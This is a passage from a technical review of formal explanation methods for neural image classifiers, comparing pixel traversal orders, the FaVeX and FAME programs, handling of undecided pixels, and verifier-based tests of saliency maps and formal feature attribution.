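#### What the sizes mean on the larger networks

On the two larger kinds of network, the verifier failed to reach a decision on many pixels within its time limit. The sizes in the last four rows include these pixels as well as those for which it found a counterexample. The explanations are therefore sufficient, but a complete verifier might shrink them further.

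The order affected how many of the explanation's pixels had a counterexample, a concrete image showing how the decision could change. On the CIFAR-10 network with about 25,000 ReLUs, the α-CROWN order gave 462.1 pixels, of which 210.4 had a counterexample. The VeriX+ order gave 468.9, of which 262.0 had one. A user who wants to see such images might well prefer the slightly larger VeriX+ explanation, which has about 52 more.

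The results for the largest networks come from only three images each, too few for a difference of a few pixels to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, for example, the three bound-based orders differ by less than 1%. The gap between them and the VeriX order is much larger and appears on every colour network, so it is far more reliable.

### LIME, SHAP and gradients as the order

Heuristic explanations such as LIME, SHAP and gradient maps provide many other rankings, but none of these papers measures how using them changes the size of the explanation. Bassan and Katz took their ranking from LIME, but they used it in both of the programs they compared, so the comparison doesn't show its effect on size.

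Tight bounds and absolute gradients rank most pixels alike at a small radius, so a gradient order might come close to the bound-based orders on GTSRB at 1%, with far less computation.

LIME's effect on explanation size is harder to predict. Its scores for whole segments may be a poor guide to small changes in single pixels, but both LIME and SHAP can detect when two segments support each other, which none of the rankings in the table can do. Whether this leads to smaller explanations is an open question.

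In the talk *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025) suggest taking pixel rankings from several statistical explanation methods, testing them and choosing the best. They present this as a way to bring the heuristic and formal research communities together.

Their results don't test the idea, because they changed the verifier and freed inputs in batches, and they report no comparison of orders. In one experiment, on a network that predicts stress for estimating aircraft fatigue, the average explanation shrank from 107 to 36 of the 216 inputs after these changes. On MNIST, the size barely changed, from 111.9 to 110.9 pixels.

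#### What choosing the best of several orders could gain

Trying several pixel orders and keeping the smallest explanation preserves the guarantee, because every candidate is proven. However, each additional order requires another complete search, which takes time. A program can abandon a run once it has kept as many pixels as the smallest explanation so far, but this saves little time with a good order, because most of the kept pixels come late in the run.

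In De Palma and colleagues' averages, choosing the best order for each network would have improved on always using the VeriX+ order by 8% in one case and by less than 2% in all the others. Choosing the best order for each image can only increase the gain, because the order that is best on average need not be best for every image. The size of the increase depends on how often the best order changes from image to image, which can't be worked out from averages.

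Trying several orders is probably most useful with a new kind of image or network. The α-CROWN order was best on four of the five colour networks but worst on three of the four digit networks, so a user who had tested it only on colour images would have chosen poorly for digits.

### How close the best order comes to the minimum

All of these experiments compare one minimal explanation with another. The smallest one found sets an upper limit on the size of the minimum explanation, so we can calculate how much larger the others are than the minimum, at least. On the GTSRB network with 100 ReLUs, the minimum explanations average at most 287.0 features, so those found with the VeriX order are at least 565 features larger than the minimum on average. The comparison doesn't show whether 287 is close to the minimum, and an untested order might cut it in half.

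Wu and colleagues conjecture that the original VeriX explanations of digits were already close to the minimum size, but the only evidence for this is the small gain on MNIST. The gain could also be small because the two pixel orders resemble each other or share a weakness. Both orders score each pixel separately, so both can miss pixels that matter only in combination.

Results from other digit networks weaken the conjecture. When De Palma and colleagues switched from the VeriX order to the VeriX+ order, their MNIST explanations shrank by 13% to 22%, so the older ones were considerably larger than necessary.

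*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) found smaller explanations for digits than VeriX+ did. Its program frees pixels in batches, without a fixed order, and then runs VeriX+ on the rest. On a convolutional MNIST network, this left an average of 113.5 pixels, while VeriX+ alone left 159.8, at least 46 more than the minimum. The result doesn't show how far VeriX+ is from the minimum on the networks of Wu and colleagues. VeriX+ left only 100.8 pixels on their convolutional network at the same radius, so the two experiments probably differ in the network or in some other part of the set-up.

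Measuring directly how much larger a minimal explanation is than the minimum requires computing the minimum. Ignatiev and colleagues could do this only for tabular data with few features. On nine datasets with 9 to 22 features, their minimal explanations were on average 2% to 32% larger than the minimum, depending on the dataset. The largest gap was on the congressional voting dataset, where minimal explanations averaged 4.56 votes and minimum ones 3.46. They conclude that minimal explanations are usually only slightly larger, and that the extra time needed to find the minimum seems hard to justify. On three other datasets, the search for minimum explanations didn't finish within the half-hour limit per dataset, and on MNIST it found none within an hour.

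Applying these percentages to images would be risky, because sixteen votes allow far fewer combinations than 784 pixels, so a poor order can't enlarge an explanation as much. On GTSRB, changing only the order made explanations almost three times as large, a much bigger difference than any in those tables.

Even without the exact minimum, a proven lower bound like Bassan and Katz's would show how much smaller an explanation could possibly be, but none of the comparisons of orders includes one. Testing more orders may turn up a smaller explanation, but it can't rule out a still smaller one.

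## Larger networks: undecided pixels and freeing pixels in batches

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal explanation only if the verifier can decide every pixel. On larger networks it often can't, and two programs from 2026 handle this differently. FaVeX, which De Palma and colleagues presented at the programming conference ECOOP, keeps a separate record of the pixels that the verifier could not decide. FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, uses a fast approximate proof to free many pixels at once.

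### When the verifier gives up

A verifier may return no answer because it runs out of time or because its method is too coarse. A coarse method can fail even on a tiny network, such as the earlier one with two hidden units that always cancel out. If the margin is 0.5 plus their difference, it is always 0.5, but interval bound propagation can only prove that it is at least −0.5. The verifier then can't rule out a change of class, and it can't find a counterexample because none exists.

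The algorithm keeps an undecided pixel, so the explanation is still sufficient but no longer guaranteed to be minimal. There is also no counterexample image to show a user for that pixel.

When Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete verifier with an approximate one, the average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels on MNIST, but only from 357.0 to 385.2 on GTSRB, where the radius was much smaller. The average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds on MNIST but stayed at about 855 seconds on GTSRB.

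When the verifier gives up on a pixel, the algorithm loses a chance to free it, but the final explanation can happen to be smaller than the minimal one a stronger verifier would find in the same order. In the six-pixel classifier with a margin of 6, going from the most important pixel to the least left four pixels in the explanation, because freeing the one with weight 4 used up most of the margin. If the verifier had run out of time on the pixels with weights 4 and 3, the algorithm would have kept both and freed the other four, whose weights sum to 5. That would have left {4, 3}, the minimum explanation.

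### Explanations without a single counterexample

De Palma and colleagues tested the standard algorithm on two kinds of convolutional network, one with about 25,000 ReLUs and the other with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million adjustable weights. They gave the verifier 60 seconds per question. It found no counterexamples on either kind of network, for digits or for CIFAR-10, so every pixel in every explanation was there because the verifier had not reached an answer.

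If a linear classifier has 200 pixels and a margin of 100, and each freed pixel can lower the margin by 1, we can safely free 99 pixels and have to keep the other 101. A verifier that overestimates every drop by a factor of two can prove that 49 pixels are safe to free, since it computes their combined drop as 98. It fails on the 50th because its estimate then reaches 100.

The standard algorithm then holds the 50th pixel fixed and tests the 51st, so again only 50 pixels vary, as in every later test. The real drop is never more than 50, so none of these tests has a counterexample, but the verifier can't prove that. The explanation ends up with 151 pixels, 50 more than necessary, and all 151 are undecided.

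### Letting the undecided pixels vary

FaVeX sorts pixels into those the verifier has proven irrelevant, those with a counterexample (which we call decisive), and those still undecided. When it tests the next pixel, it lets that pixel vary together with the irrelevant and undecided ones.

In the example with 200 pixels, the number of varying pixels now keeps growing after the 49th. The 50th to the 99th are undecided. When the 100th varies as well, the real drop reaches 100 and the two classes tie. A tie again counts as unsafe, so a counterexample exists. FaVeX marks this pixel as decisive and fixes it, then does the same with each of the remaining 100. The result is 49 proven pixels, 50 undecided and 101 decisive.

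Here the decisive pixels happen to be a minimal explanation by themselves, as they are whenever the proven and undecided pixels can all vary together without changing the decision. But the verifier hasn't proven that they can, so the guarantee covers only the decisive and undecided pixels together. If the undecided pixels can't all vary safely, the search has missed a counterexample among the varying pixels. A later search may find it while testing another pixel, and FaVeX would then mark that pixel as decisive even though the counterexample doesn't depend on it.

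The example also shows how much the three groups depend on the traversal order. All 200 pixels have the same effect, and the only difference between an undecided pixel and a decisive one is that FaVeX tested the undecided one earlier.

#### Nine features, two results

De Palma and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network trained on breast cancer data. The network takes nine features as input instead of pixels. Each freed feature may move by 0.6, and the program tests the features in numerical order.

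| Feature | Standard algorithm | With undecided features varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proven irrelevant | proven irrelevant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | no answer, so fixed | no answer, but still varies |
| 8 | proven irrelevant | counterexample |
| 9 | no answer, so fixed | counterexample |

The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}, and only feature 6 has a counterexample. The new explanation, {6, 7, 8, 9}, is larger, but features 6, 8 and 9 all have counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues describe these three as more important to the outcome than feature 7.

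Feature 8 makes this hard to accept. The standard run proved that no change to features 1 to 5 and 8 can alter the decision, so the counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7. It is therefore evidence that feature 7 matters, at least in combination, and doesn't support calling feature 8 the more important of the two.

The example also conflicts with the published definition, which allows a feature in the explanation only if the verifier cannot prove that it can vary along with the proven features. The verifier has proven that feature 8 can, so the three-way result can contain a feature that the same verifier could have removed.

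#### Results with 230,000 ReLUs

The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller networks and three for the larger ones, at the same radii as in the comparison of traversal orders.

| ReLUs and image set | Method | Size | Decisive | Undecided | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, MNIST | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 45 |
| | three-way | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 |
| 25,000, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 150 |
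| | three-way | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 |
| 230,000, MNIST | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 239 |
| | three-way | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 425 |
| | three-way | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 |

The explanations grow by less than 3%, because a proof now also has to cover the undecided pixels, which the verifier has already failed to settle. In return, the user gets a counterexample for between 45% and 64% of the explanation's pixels, in a third of the time or less. Much of the time saved probably comes from the counterexamples, since finding one ends a question early, while an undecided question can run until the time limit.

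De Palma and colleagues show one digit for which the standard explanation covers a large part of the image, while the decisive pixels cover a small part and suggest an easily understood way to change it into another digit. This is an improvement for someone looking at the picture. But it is only one example, and on the largest network the decisive pixels still make up about a quarter of the digit image on average.

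#### How FaVeX saves time

FaVeX saves time in three other ways. It starts with binary search but switches to testing pixels one at a time after the first single pixel fails, because later batches rarely pass.

FaVeX also reuses the verifier's work. When the bounds don't settle a question, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be on or off, splits the question into those two cases and tries again on each. Consecutive questions differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX saves the final list of cases and starts the next question from there.

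The third method speeds up the search for counterexamples by starting from the image that came closest to changing class in the previous search and changing only the newly tested pixel. If that image still had the original class and changing the one pixel changes its class, there is more reason to call the pixel "decisive". However, FaVeX first tries an ordinary search over all the varying pixels, and a counterexample from that search may depend mostly on other pixels.

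On small networks, FaVeX was 3 to 16 times faster than binary search alone and returned explanations of the same size. The gains were much smaller on the networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. FaVeX took 74 minutes on digits, compared with 133 for testing pixels one at a time, but on CIFAR-10 it took 109 minutes, compared with 114. Saving the cases didn't help on these larger networks, probably because they have so many ReLUs to split on that a split useful for one question is seldom useful for the next. The narrower search did help on digits, where it raised the number of decisive pixels from 151 to 196.

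These networks are also easier to verify than most networks of their size, because their training made them robust to small changes. De Palma and colleagues note that an explanation still takes on the order of an hour per image, and that the networks are smaller than those used in practice.

### The circularity objection

FaVeX still needs a traversal order. Boumazouza and colleagues object in general to requiring one. They call it "a circular dependency" because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what we wanted the explanation for.

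The proof holds for any pixel order, so the circularity doesn't affect it. In practice, a rough ranking from gradients or bounds is enough to start with, and a better one only makes the explanation smaller. The circularity matters more when the formal explanation is used as an independent check on a heuristic one. If LIME supplied the order, the pixels with high LIME scores were considered last and were the most likely to stay in the explanation, so some of the agreement between the two comes from the order.

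The simplest way to avoid ordering the pixels would be to test each one separately and free every one that passes. This fails for the earlier pair of pixels that can replace each other, because each passes when tested alone, so both would be freed.

Keeping several pixels at once is safe because freeing more pixels can't remove a counterexample. So a program can test many pixels in parallel and keep each one for which it finds a counterexample. Freeing many pixels at once is harder because it requires a proof that covers all of them changing together.

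### One proof for a whole batch

FAME gets such a proof from CROWN, the method that encloses a network's output between linear functions of the pixels. For each rival class $j$, CROWN provides an upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class $c$:

$$f_j(x') - f_c(x') \;\leq\; -B_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

This holds for every allowed image $x'$. At the original image the sum is 0, so $B_j$ is the lead over rival $j$ that CROWN can still guarantee there. We can think of it as a budget. Freeing pixel $i$ uses up at most $c_{ji}$ of it, which is the largest value that $w_{ji}(x'_i - x_i)$ can take within the radius. A set $F$ of pixels can vary together if no rival's budget runs out:

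$$\sum_{i \in F} c_{ji} < B_j \quad \text{for every rival } j$$

Boumazouza and colleagues also accept a sum equal to $B_j$, which would allow a tie. The pixels' contributions can be added even though the network isn't linear, because the bound is linear and holds for every combination of changes.

The classifier with two interchangeable pixels shows how this works. Its score is $\max(p_1, p_2) + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$, and we now let the pixels take any value between 0 and 1. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so the score is always at least

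$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2 + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$$

For the image (1, 1, 1), this gives a budget of 0.6. Freeing $p_1$ uses 0.5, freeing $p_2$ uses 0.5 and freeing $p_3$ uses 0.1. Freeing $p_1$ alone fits the budget, but freeing both $p_1$ and $p_2$ would use 1, so the bound correctly does not certify that they can be freed together.

The bound is also too conservative. After freeing $p_1$, the remaining budget is slightly too small to free $p_3$, although the real score would never fall below 0.5 with both free. If a bound is very loose, some budget may be zero or negative even at the original image, and then the method can't free any pixels.

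#### Packing the knapsack

Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a capacity, each pixel uses a certain amount of every capacity, and we want to fit in as many pixels as possible without exceeding any of them. With two classes there is only one capacity, and it is optimal to take the pixels that use the least of it first, as it was for the linear classifier. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, because a pixel that uses little of one rival's capacity may use a lot of another's.

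FAME therefore uses a simple rule. It divides each cost by the budget it draws on, notes the largest of these shares for every pixel, and takes the pixel whose largest share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20 for two rivals:

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| b | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
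| c | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME takes pixel c first and then pixel a, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Pixel b would raise the first total to 12, so it has to stay. In the experiments on digits and traffic signs, this rule took about a tenth of the time an exact solver needed for a single batch, and it left only six to nine more pixels in the explanation.

#### Limiting how many pixels vary

A bound that covers changes to the whole image is loose because each hidden unit can take a wide range of values. FAME tightens the bound by considering only images that differ from the original in at most $m$ pixels. The range of a first-layer hidden unit then depends only on the $m$ pixels that can affect it most.

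The tighter bound is valid only for batches of at most $m$ pixels. With $m = 1$ in the example, either $p_1$ or $p_2$ always stays bright, so the maximum is always 1 and both pixels cost nothing. Anyone who ignored the limit would free both, which is wrong. (The published pseudocode checks the size of the batch before adding a pixel, so it would let in one pixel too many. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone reimplementing the method should correct it.)

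A larger $m$ allows larger batches but gives a looser bound. FAME tries every $m$ from 1 up to the number of pixels left and keeps the largest batch it finds. It then computes new bounds that let all the freed pixels vary along with at most $m$ others, and repeats this until it can't free another batch.

It then tests the remaining pixels one by one, still with CROWN. In the example, $p_3$ passes. Only $p_1$ and $p_3$ vary, so $p_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, and the score can fall only to 0.5. This leaves {$p_2$}, a minimal explanation.

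On a real network, the result at this point is minimal only relative to what CROWN can prove, and a stronger verifier might free more pixels. FAME therefore has an optional second phase that searches for counterexamples to identify pixels that have to stay, then runs VeriX+ on the others.

### What FAME gained

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on two fully connected and two convolutional networks, with a radius of 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB. Each cell gives the average number of pixels, followed in brackets by the average time in seconds.

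| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one batch | FAME, repeated batches | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9) | 448.4 (0.4) | 225.1 (8.8) | 224.4 (13.7) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7) | 190.3 (0.5) | 122.1 (5.6) | 113.5 (33.8) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2) | 243.2 (1.0) | 332.7 (5.3) | 332.7 (9.3) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0) | 379.3 (1.4) | 322.4 (7.4) | 322.4 (138.1) |

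On three of the four networks, the final explanation was smaller than the one from VeriX+ alone, by 20% and 29% on the digit networks and by 5% on the convolutional GTSRB traffic-sign network. Boumazouza and colleagues claim consistent gains in both size and time, but on the fully connected GTSRB network the explanation was 6% larger, though it took 9 seconds to compute instead of 56. On the fully connected digit network, the times were practically equal.

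The averages in the same GTSRB row also conflict. A single batch left 243.2 pixels and repeated batches left 332.7, although repeating the step can't increase the number left for the same image. The two averages probably come from different images or settings, but there is no explanation in the paper. If 243.2 were right, FAME would clearly beat VeriX+ on this network, so the row is weak evidence either way.

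The largest speed-up that Boumazouza and colleagues report is a factor of 25, for the convolutional GTSRB network, where repeated batches took 7.4 seconds and VeriX+ took 185. After those batches, FAME hadn't yet shown that its explanation was minimal. The second phase took another two minutes and found no more pixels to free, so the explanation was already minimal or very nearly so.

The approximate explanations were also closer to minimal than the paper suggests. It reports an average "distance to minimality" of 44 and 104 pixels for the two digit networks, but the second phase removed only 0.7 and 8.6 pixels on average. The larger figures appear to count the pixels that the counterexample search left undecided, which makes them upper limits on the distance.

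In the original VeriX+ results, explanations averaged 179.5 and 100.8 pixels on the two digit networks, fewer than FAME's final 224.4 and 113.5. Boumazouza and colleagues used networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, at the same radii, so the images, time limits or verifier settings must differ. A shorter time limit, for example, would leave more pixels undecided and make VeriX+ look worse. It is unclear how much of FAME's advantage on digits would remain if someone reran both programs under the same conditions.

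#### A residual network

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers. In this residual network, some layers add their input back to their output. The radius was 0.8%, and freeing a pixel freed all three of its colour values. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, so there is no minimal explanation to compare with FAME's.

One batch freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the bounds over the whole image were too loose. Repeated batches freed 476.4 pixels, or 47% of the image, in about 32 minutes. This is the best evidence that repeatedly tightening the bounds matters, and matters more in deeper networks.

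The complete procedure, however, freed only 240.8 pixels on average. It runs the repeated batches and then tests single pixels, so it should free at least as many as the batches alone. Boumazouza and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The explanation contains about 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right, and either is more than half the image. The proof is valuable, but a reader could learn little from an explanation that large.

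### How much of the order remains

FAME does not need to be given a traversal order at the start, but it still uses orders at several later points. Its later tests of single pixels follow an order, and so does the final run of VeriX+, which uses its usual ranking by bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME as eliminating the traversal order, but they also call a good order crucial for that final run.

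FAME's greedy step also ranks the pixels. A pixel's largest share of a budget doesn't depend on which pixels are already in the batch, so within one round FAME sorts the pixels by this share and goes through them from smallest to largest, freeing each one that still fits. This is the deletion algorithm with a very fast, approximate check. Unlike VeriX+, FAME calculates these shares from a bound on many pixels changing together and recalculates them after every batch.

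FAME's rule can avoid a mistake that rankings of single pixels make, but whether it does depends on which valid linear bound it uses. In the earlier example with the score $\max(p_1, \min(p_2, p_3)) + 0.1\,p_2 + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$, testing the least important pixel first on the image (1, 1, 1) led to {$p_2$, $p_3$} instead of the smaller explanation {$p_1$}. One bound replaces the maximum with $p_1$. Freeing $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ can then lower the bound by up to 1, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. The budget is 0.7, so the rule frees $p_2$ and $p_3$ and finds {$p_1$}. Another bound replaces the maximum with the average of $p_1$ and $p_2 + p_3 - 1$. The amounts are then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so the rule frees $p_1$ first and has to keep the other two.

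So the choice of bound now partly replaces the ranking. Boumazouza and colleagues didn't run the greedy step with the pixels in random or reversed order, which would have shown how much FAME's results still depend on sorting them well.

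## How to test whether a saliency map has missed a pixel that matters

So far, saliency maps have set the order in which pixels are traversed, and a bad map could only make the explanation larger. A verifier can also test whether a map's dark areas are safe to ignore.

Counting how many pixels of a formal explanation the map highlights is an unreliable test, because the result depends too much on which explanation the program happens to find.

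### Overlap with a single explanation

Suppose a linear classifier has pixel weights 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a margin of 6, and a map highlights the pixels with weights 4 and 3. If the program returns the explanation {3, 2, 1, 1}, the map seems to have missed three pixels and highlighted one that is not needed. But {4, 3} is also a minimal explanation, and the smallest of the eight for this image. The program would have returned {4, 3} with another traversal order, and the map would have matched it exactly.

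*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a pixel as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. In the linear example, every pixel is relevant, even those with weight 1, and none is necessary. One of the paper's own examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that returns 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. If all four are 1, any two of the first three form a minimal explanation. The first three features are therefore relevant but not necessary, and the fourth is irrelevant.

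A saliency map has missed something if it ranks a necessary pixel low, or if the classifier's decision can change while all the highlighted pixels stay fixed. Omitting a relevant pixel is not a mistake in itself, because minimal explanations also leave some out.

### Fixing the top-ranked pixels

To test for the second problem, we fix the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, let the others vary within the radius, and run the verifier once. A counterexample proves that these $k$ pixels are not sufficient.

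Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this check on LIME and Anchors explanations of boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In one example, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset matches all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

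A counterexample also shows that every minimal explanation contains at least one pixel ranked below the top $k$. If a minimal explanation contained only top-$k$ pixels, fixing the top $k$ would have ruled out the counterexample.

The result depends heavily on $k$. If the smallest explanation has 100 pixels, the top 50 pixels of any map will fail. Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to return as many features as were in a minimal explanation their program had already found, so they knew a sufficient set of that size existed. The test is still strict, because a map with one wrong pixel in its top $k$ can fail just like a map that is wrong throughout.

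The result of the test also depends on the radius. In the boosted-tree experiments, the freed features could take any value, and Ignatiev and colleagues find it unsurprising that explanations based on nearby samples fail under that condition. A gradient map describes the network only close to the image, so a small radius gives a fairer test.

### Finding how many top-ranked pixels suffice

Instead of choosing $k$, we can find the smallest $k$ for which the top $k$ pixels suffice. Sufficiency is monotone in $k$, so a binary search works, taking about ten checks for 784 pixels.

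We then compare $k$ with the size of a minimal explanation. Suppose $k$ is 400 and the program has found a minimal explanation with 180 pixels. Anyone who relies on the map needs 220 more pixels to get the same guarantee. The search also shows that the pixel at rank 400 is relevant, although the map ranked it low. The top 400 pixels suffice and the top 399 do not, and Huang and colleagues prove that in such a case every minimal explanation within the top 400 contains the 400th pixel.

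If the deletion algorithm has already gone through the pixels in the map's order, from least to most important, we can read off $k$ without new checks. The algorithm frees pixels from the bottom of the ranking until it reaches the first one it has to keep, which has rank $k$. The explanation it returns lies within the top $k$, and the other pixels in the top $k$ turned out to be superfluous.

A large $k$ shows that we can't treat a few top-ranked pixels as sufficient. It doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because when two pixels can replace each other, a map can measure the effect of each single pixel correctly and still rank both too low.

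If several hundred black pixels all score zero and $k$ falls among them, the exact value of $k$ depends on how the program broke the tie. It is better to fix or free the tied pixels as a block. The same applies to the pixels in a LIME segment.

Ten checks can still take a while, because each may free hundreds of pixels. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, repeated this kind of binary search many times per image. On a fully connected digit network with a radius of 8%, a check took about half a second on average, so ten would take about five seconds. That average excludes the fifth of the images that exceeded the time limit. On a convolutional digit network with a radius of 15%, a round of checks running in parallel took 19 seconds. If the verifier returns no answer for some values of $k$, the result is a range from the largest $k$ with a counterexample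 to the smallest $k$ with a proof.

### Freeing a single pixel

To test whether a pixel is necessary, we let its value vary and fix all the others. If the class can change, the pixel is necessary. Huang and colleagues show why one check is enough. If some minimal explanation omitted the pixel, fixing all the other pixels would fix every pixel in that explanation, so the class could not change.

Testing a whole digit image takes 784 of these checks, each of them fast. If a check shows that a pixel is necessary and the map ranks it low, that is the strongest evidence against the map, because every formal explanation contains that pixel.

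Changing one pixel within a small radius can seldom use up the whole margin, so positive results should be rare. Limited evidence from images supports this. For one traffic sign, Izza and Marques-Silva listed 100 groups of pixels, averaging 59 pixels each, that can change the class together but not if any pixel in the group stays fixed. A map can therefore pass this test on every pixel and still be bad.

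We can also free a whole region at once, such as everything the map shows as dark background. If the class can change, every minimal explanation contains at least one pixel from that region. This still takes only one check and has a much better chance of finding a problem than freeing a single pixel.

### Checking whether a pixel is in any explanation

A map can also make the opposite mistake and highlight an irrelevant pixel. The gradient did this in the three-pixel network, where its top-ranked pixel was in no minimal explanation at a radius of 50%.

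A pixel is relevant if some set of pixels is sufficient with it and insufficient without it. Given such a set, two checks confirm that the pixel is relevant. The deletion algorithm finds such a set whenever it keeps a pixel because of a counterexample, so a practical test is to run the algorithm with several traversal orders and see whether it ever keeps the pixel for this reason.

Proving that a pixel is irrelevant is much harder, because we have to rule out every possible set. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance for neural networks is in the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, which roughly means that a computer could solve it by guessing the right set and checking it with a solver for NP-complete problems. They also cite a proof that deciding relevance is as hard as any problem in this class when the classifier is a DNF formula, a list of conditions of which at least one must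 hold. A ReLU network can reproduce such a formula on inputs of 0 and 1, so deciding relevance is unlikely to be easier for networks with those inputs.

Huang and colleagues also give a search procedure for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when an input rises. A solver proposes a set that contains the feature being tested. If the set is insufficient, the procedure also rules out all its subsets. If the set suffices even without the feature, the procedure also rules out all larger sets that include this one. For the irrelevant fourth feature in their example, the procedure has to examine at least six of the eight possible sets. The run printed in the paper stops after five because its last step rules out the wrong sets. An image with hundreds of pixels has far too many sets to use this procedure routinely.

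### Explanations and class-changing sets

A class-changing set, which papers call a contrastive explanation, is a group of pixels that can change the decision when they vary together, but not if any one of them stays fixed. As with adversarial examples, the minimal explanations are the sets that contain at least one pixel from every class-changing set and would no longer do so if any pixel were removed.

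Conversely, the class-changing sets are the sets that contain at least one pixel from every minimal explanation and would no longer do so if any pixel were removed. Each list therefore determines the other. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this duality holds at any radius and trace it to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. The linear example has eight minimal explanations and nine class-changing sets, and {4, 3} is both.

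The duality means that a pixel is relevant exactly when it belongs to some class-changing set, and necessary exactly when it is a class-changing set by itself. We can use this to find pixels that a map has missed when its top $k$ pixels do not suffice and the verifier has returned a counterexample. We take the pixels that the counterexample changed and fix them at their original values one at a time. We keep a pixel fixed if the remaining free pixels can still change the class, and free it again otherwise. The pixels still free at the end form a class-changing set, so they are all relevant, and the map ranked them all below $k$.

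This takes one check for each pixel that the counterexample changes, which can be a large part of the image. When Izza and Marques-Silva let all the pixels vary, the first counterexample changed 49% to 72% of them on digit networks and 99% on traffic-sign networks. If the verifier stops without an answer, we free the pixel again, but we have no proof that it is relevant.

#### Listing them all

The duality also makes it possible to list every explanation. The method of Izza and Marques-Silva uses a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints, and repeats these steps:

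1. The solver divides the pixels into fixed and free ones in a way that the constraints collected so far allow.
2. The verifier checks whether the free pixels can change the class.
3. If they can, the program shrinks them to a class-changing set and records it. From then on, every division must fix at least one pixel in that set.
4. If they can't, the program shrinks the fixed pixels to a minimal explanation and records it. From then on, every division must free at least one pixel in that explanation.

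Both lists are complete when no division is left, but this is rarely realistic for images. A linear classifier with 20 pixels of equal weight, any 11 of which suffice, has 167,960 minimal explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 class-changing sets per image, and finding them took an average of 253 seconds for traffic signs and almost two hours for digits.

### The share of explanations that contain a pixel

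A complete list would let us score each pixel by how often it appears. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution of pixel $i$ as

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{\text{number of minimal explanations that contain } i}{\text{number of minimal explanations}}$$

A pixel's score is the share of minimal explanations that include it, so an irrelevant pixel scores 0 and a necessary one scores 1. In one example with features instead of pixels, a model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 a year. The prediction has two minimal explanations, education with working hours and education with marital status. Education therefore scores 1, while working hours and marital status each score 0.5. LIME and SHAP both gave a nonzero score to a feature that is in neither explanation.

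Yu and colleagues mention the criticism that this measure ignores the size of the explanations. Belonging to an explanation with two pixels arguably means more than belonging to one with ten. They therefore define a weighted version in which an explanation with $n$ pixels adds $1/n$ to the count instead of 1. Izza and Marques-Silva use another variant, which counts class-changing sets instead of explanations. The three measures rank the pixels of the linear example differently:

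| Weight of the pixel | Share of explanations | Weighted share | Share of class-changing sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/8 | 0.22 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 4/8 | 0.16 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 6/8 | 0.22 | 4/9 |
| 1 (each of the three) | 4/8 | 0.14 | 4/9 |

The plain share ranks the pixel with weight 2 above the pixel with weight 4, although the pixel with weight 2 has only half the effect on the margin. It appears only in explanations that also need one or two pixels of weight 1. There are three ways to choose those pixels, and each counts as a separate explanation.

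Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, call formal feature attribution an unbiased measure of influence. (Finite automata are simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it.) The measure is unbiased in the sense that it doesn't favour any one explanation, but the table shows that it need not reflect the size of a pixel's effect. This mismatch is likely to be worse in photographs, where many pixels can substitute for one another. Cooper and Amgoud warn that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, which would distort the shares further.

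Yu and colleagues report that deciding whether a pixel's share exceeds a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether the pixel is relevant, so they stop the listing early and compute the shares from the explanations found by then. They also direct the search at class-changing sets and collect explanations as a by-product, because they found that the search has to collect many sets of one kind before it starts producing the other.

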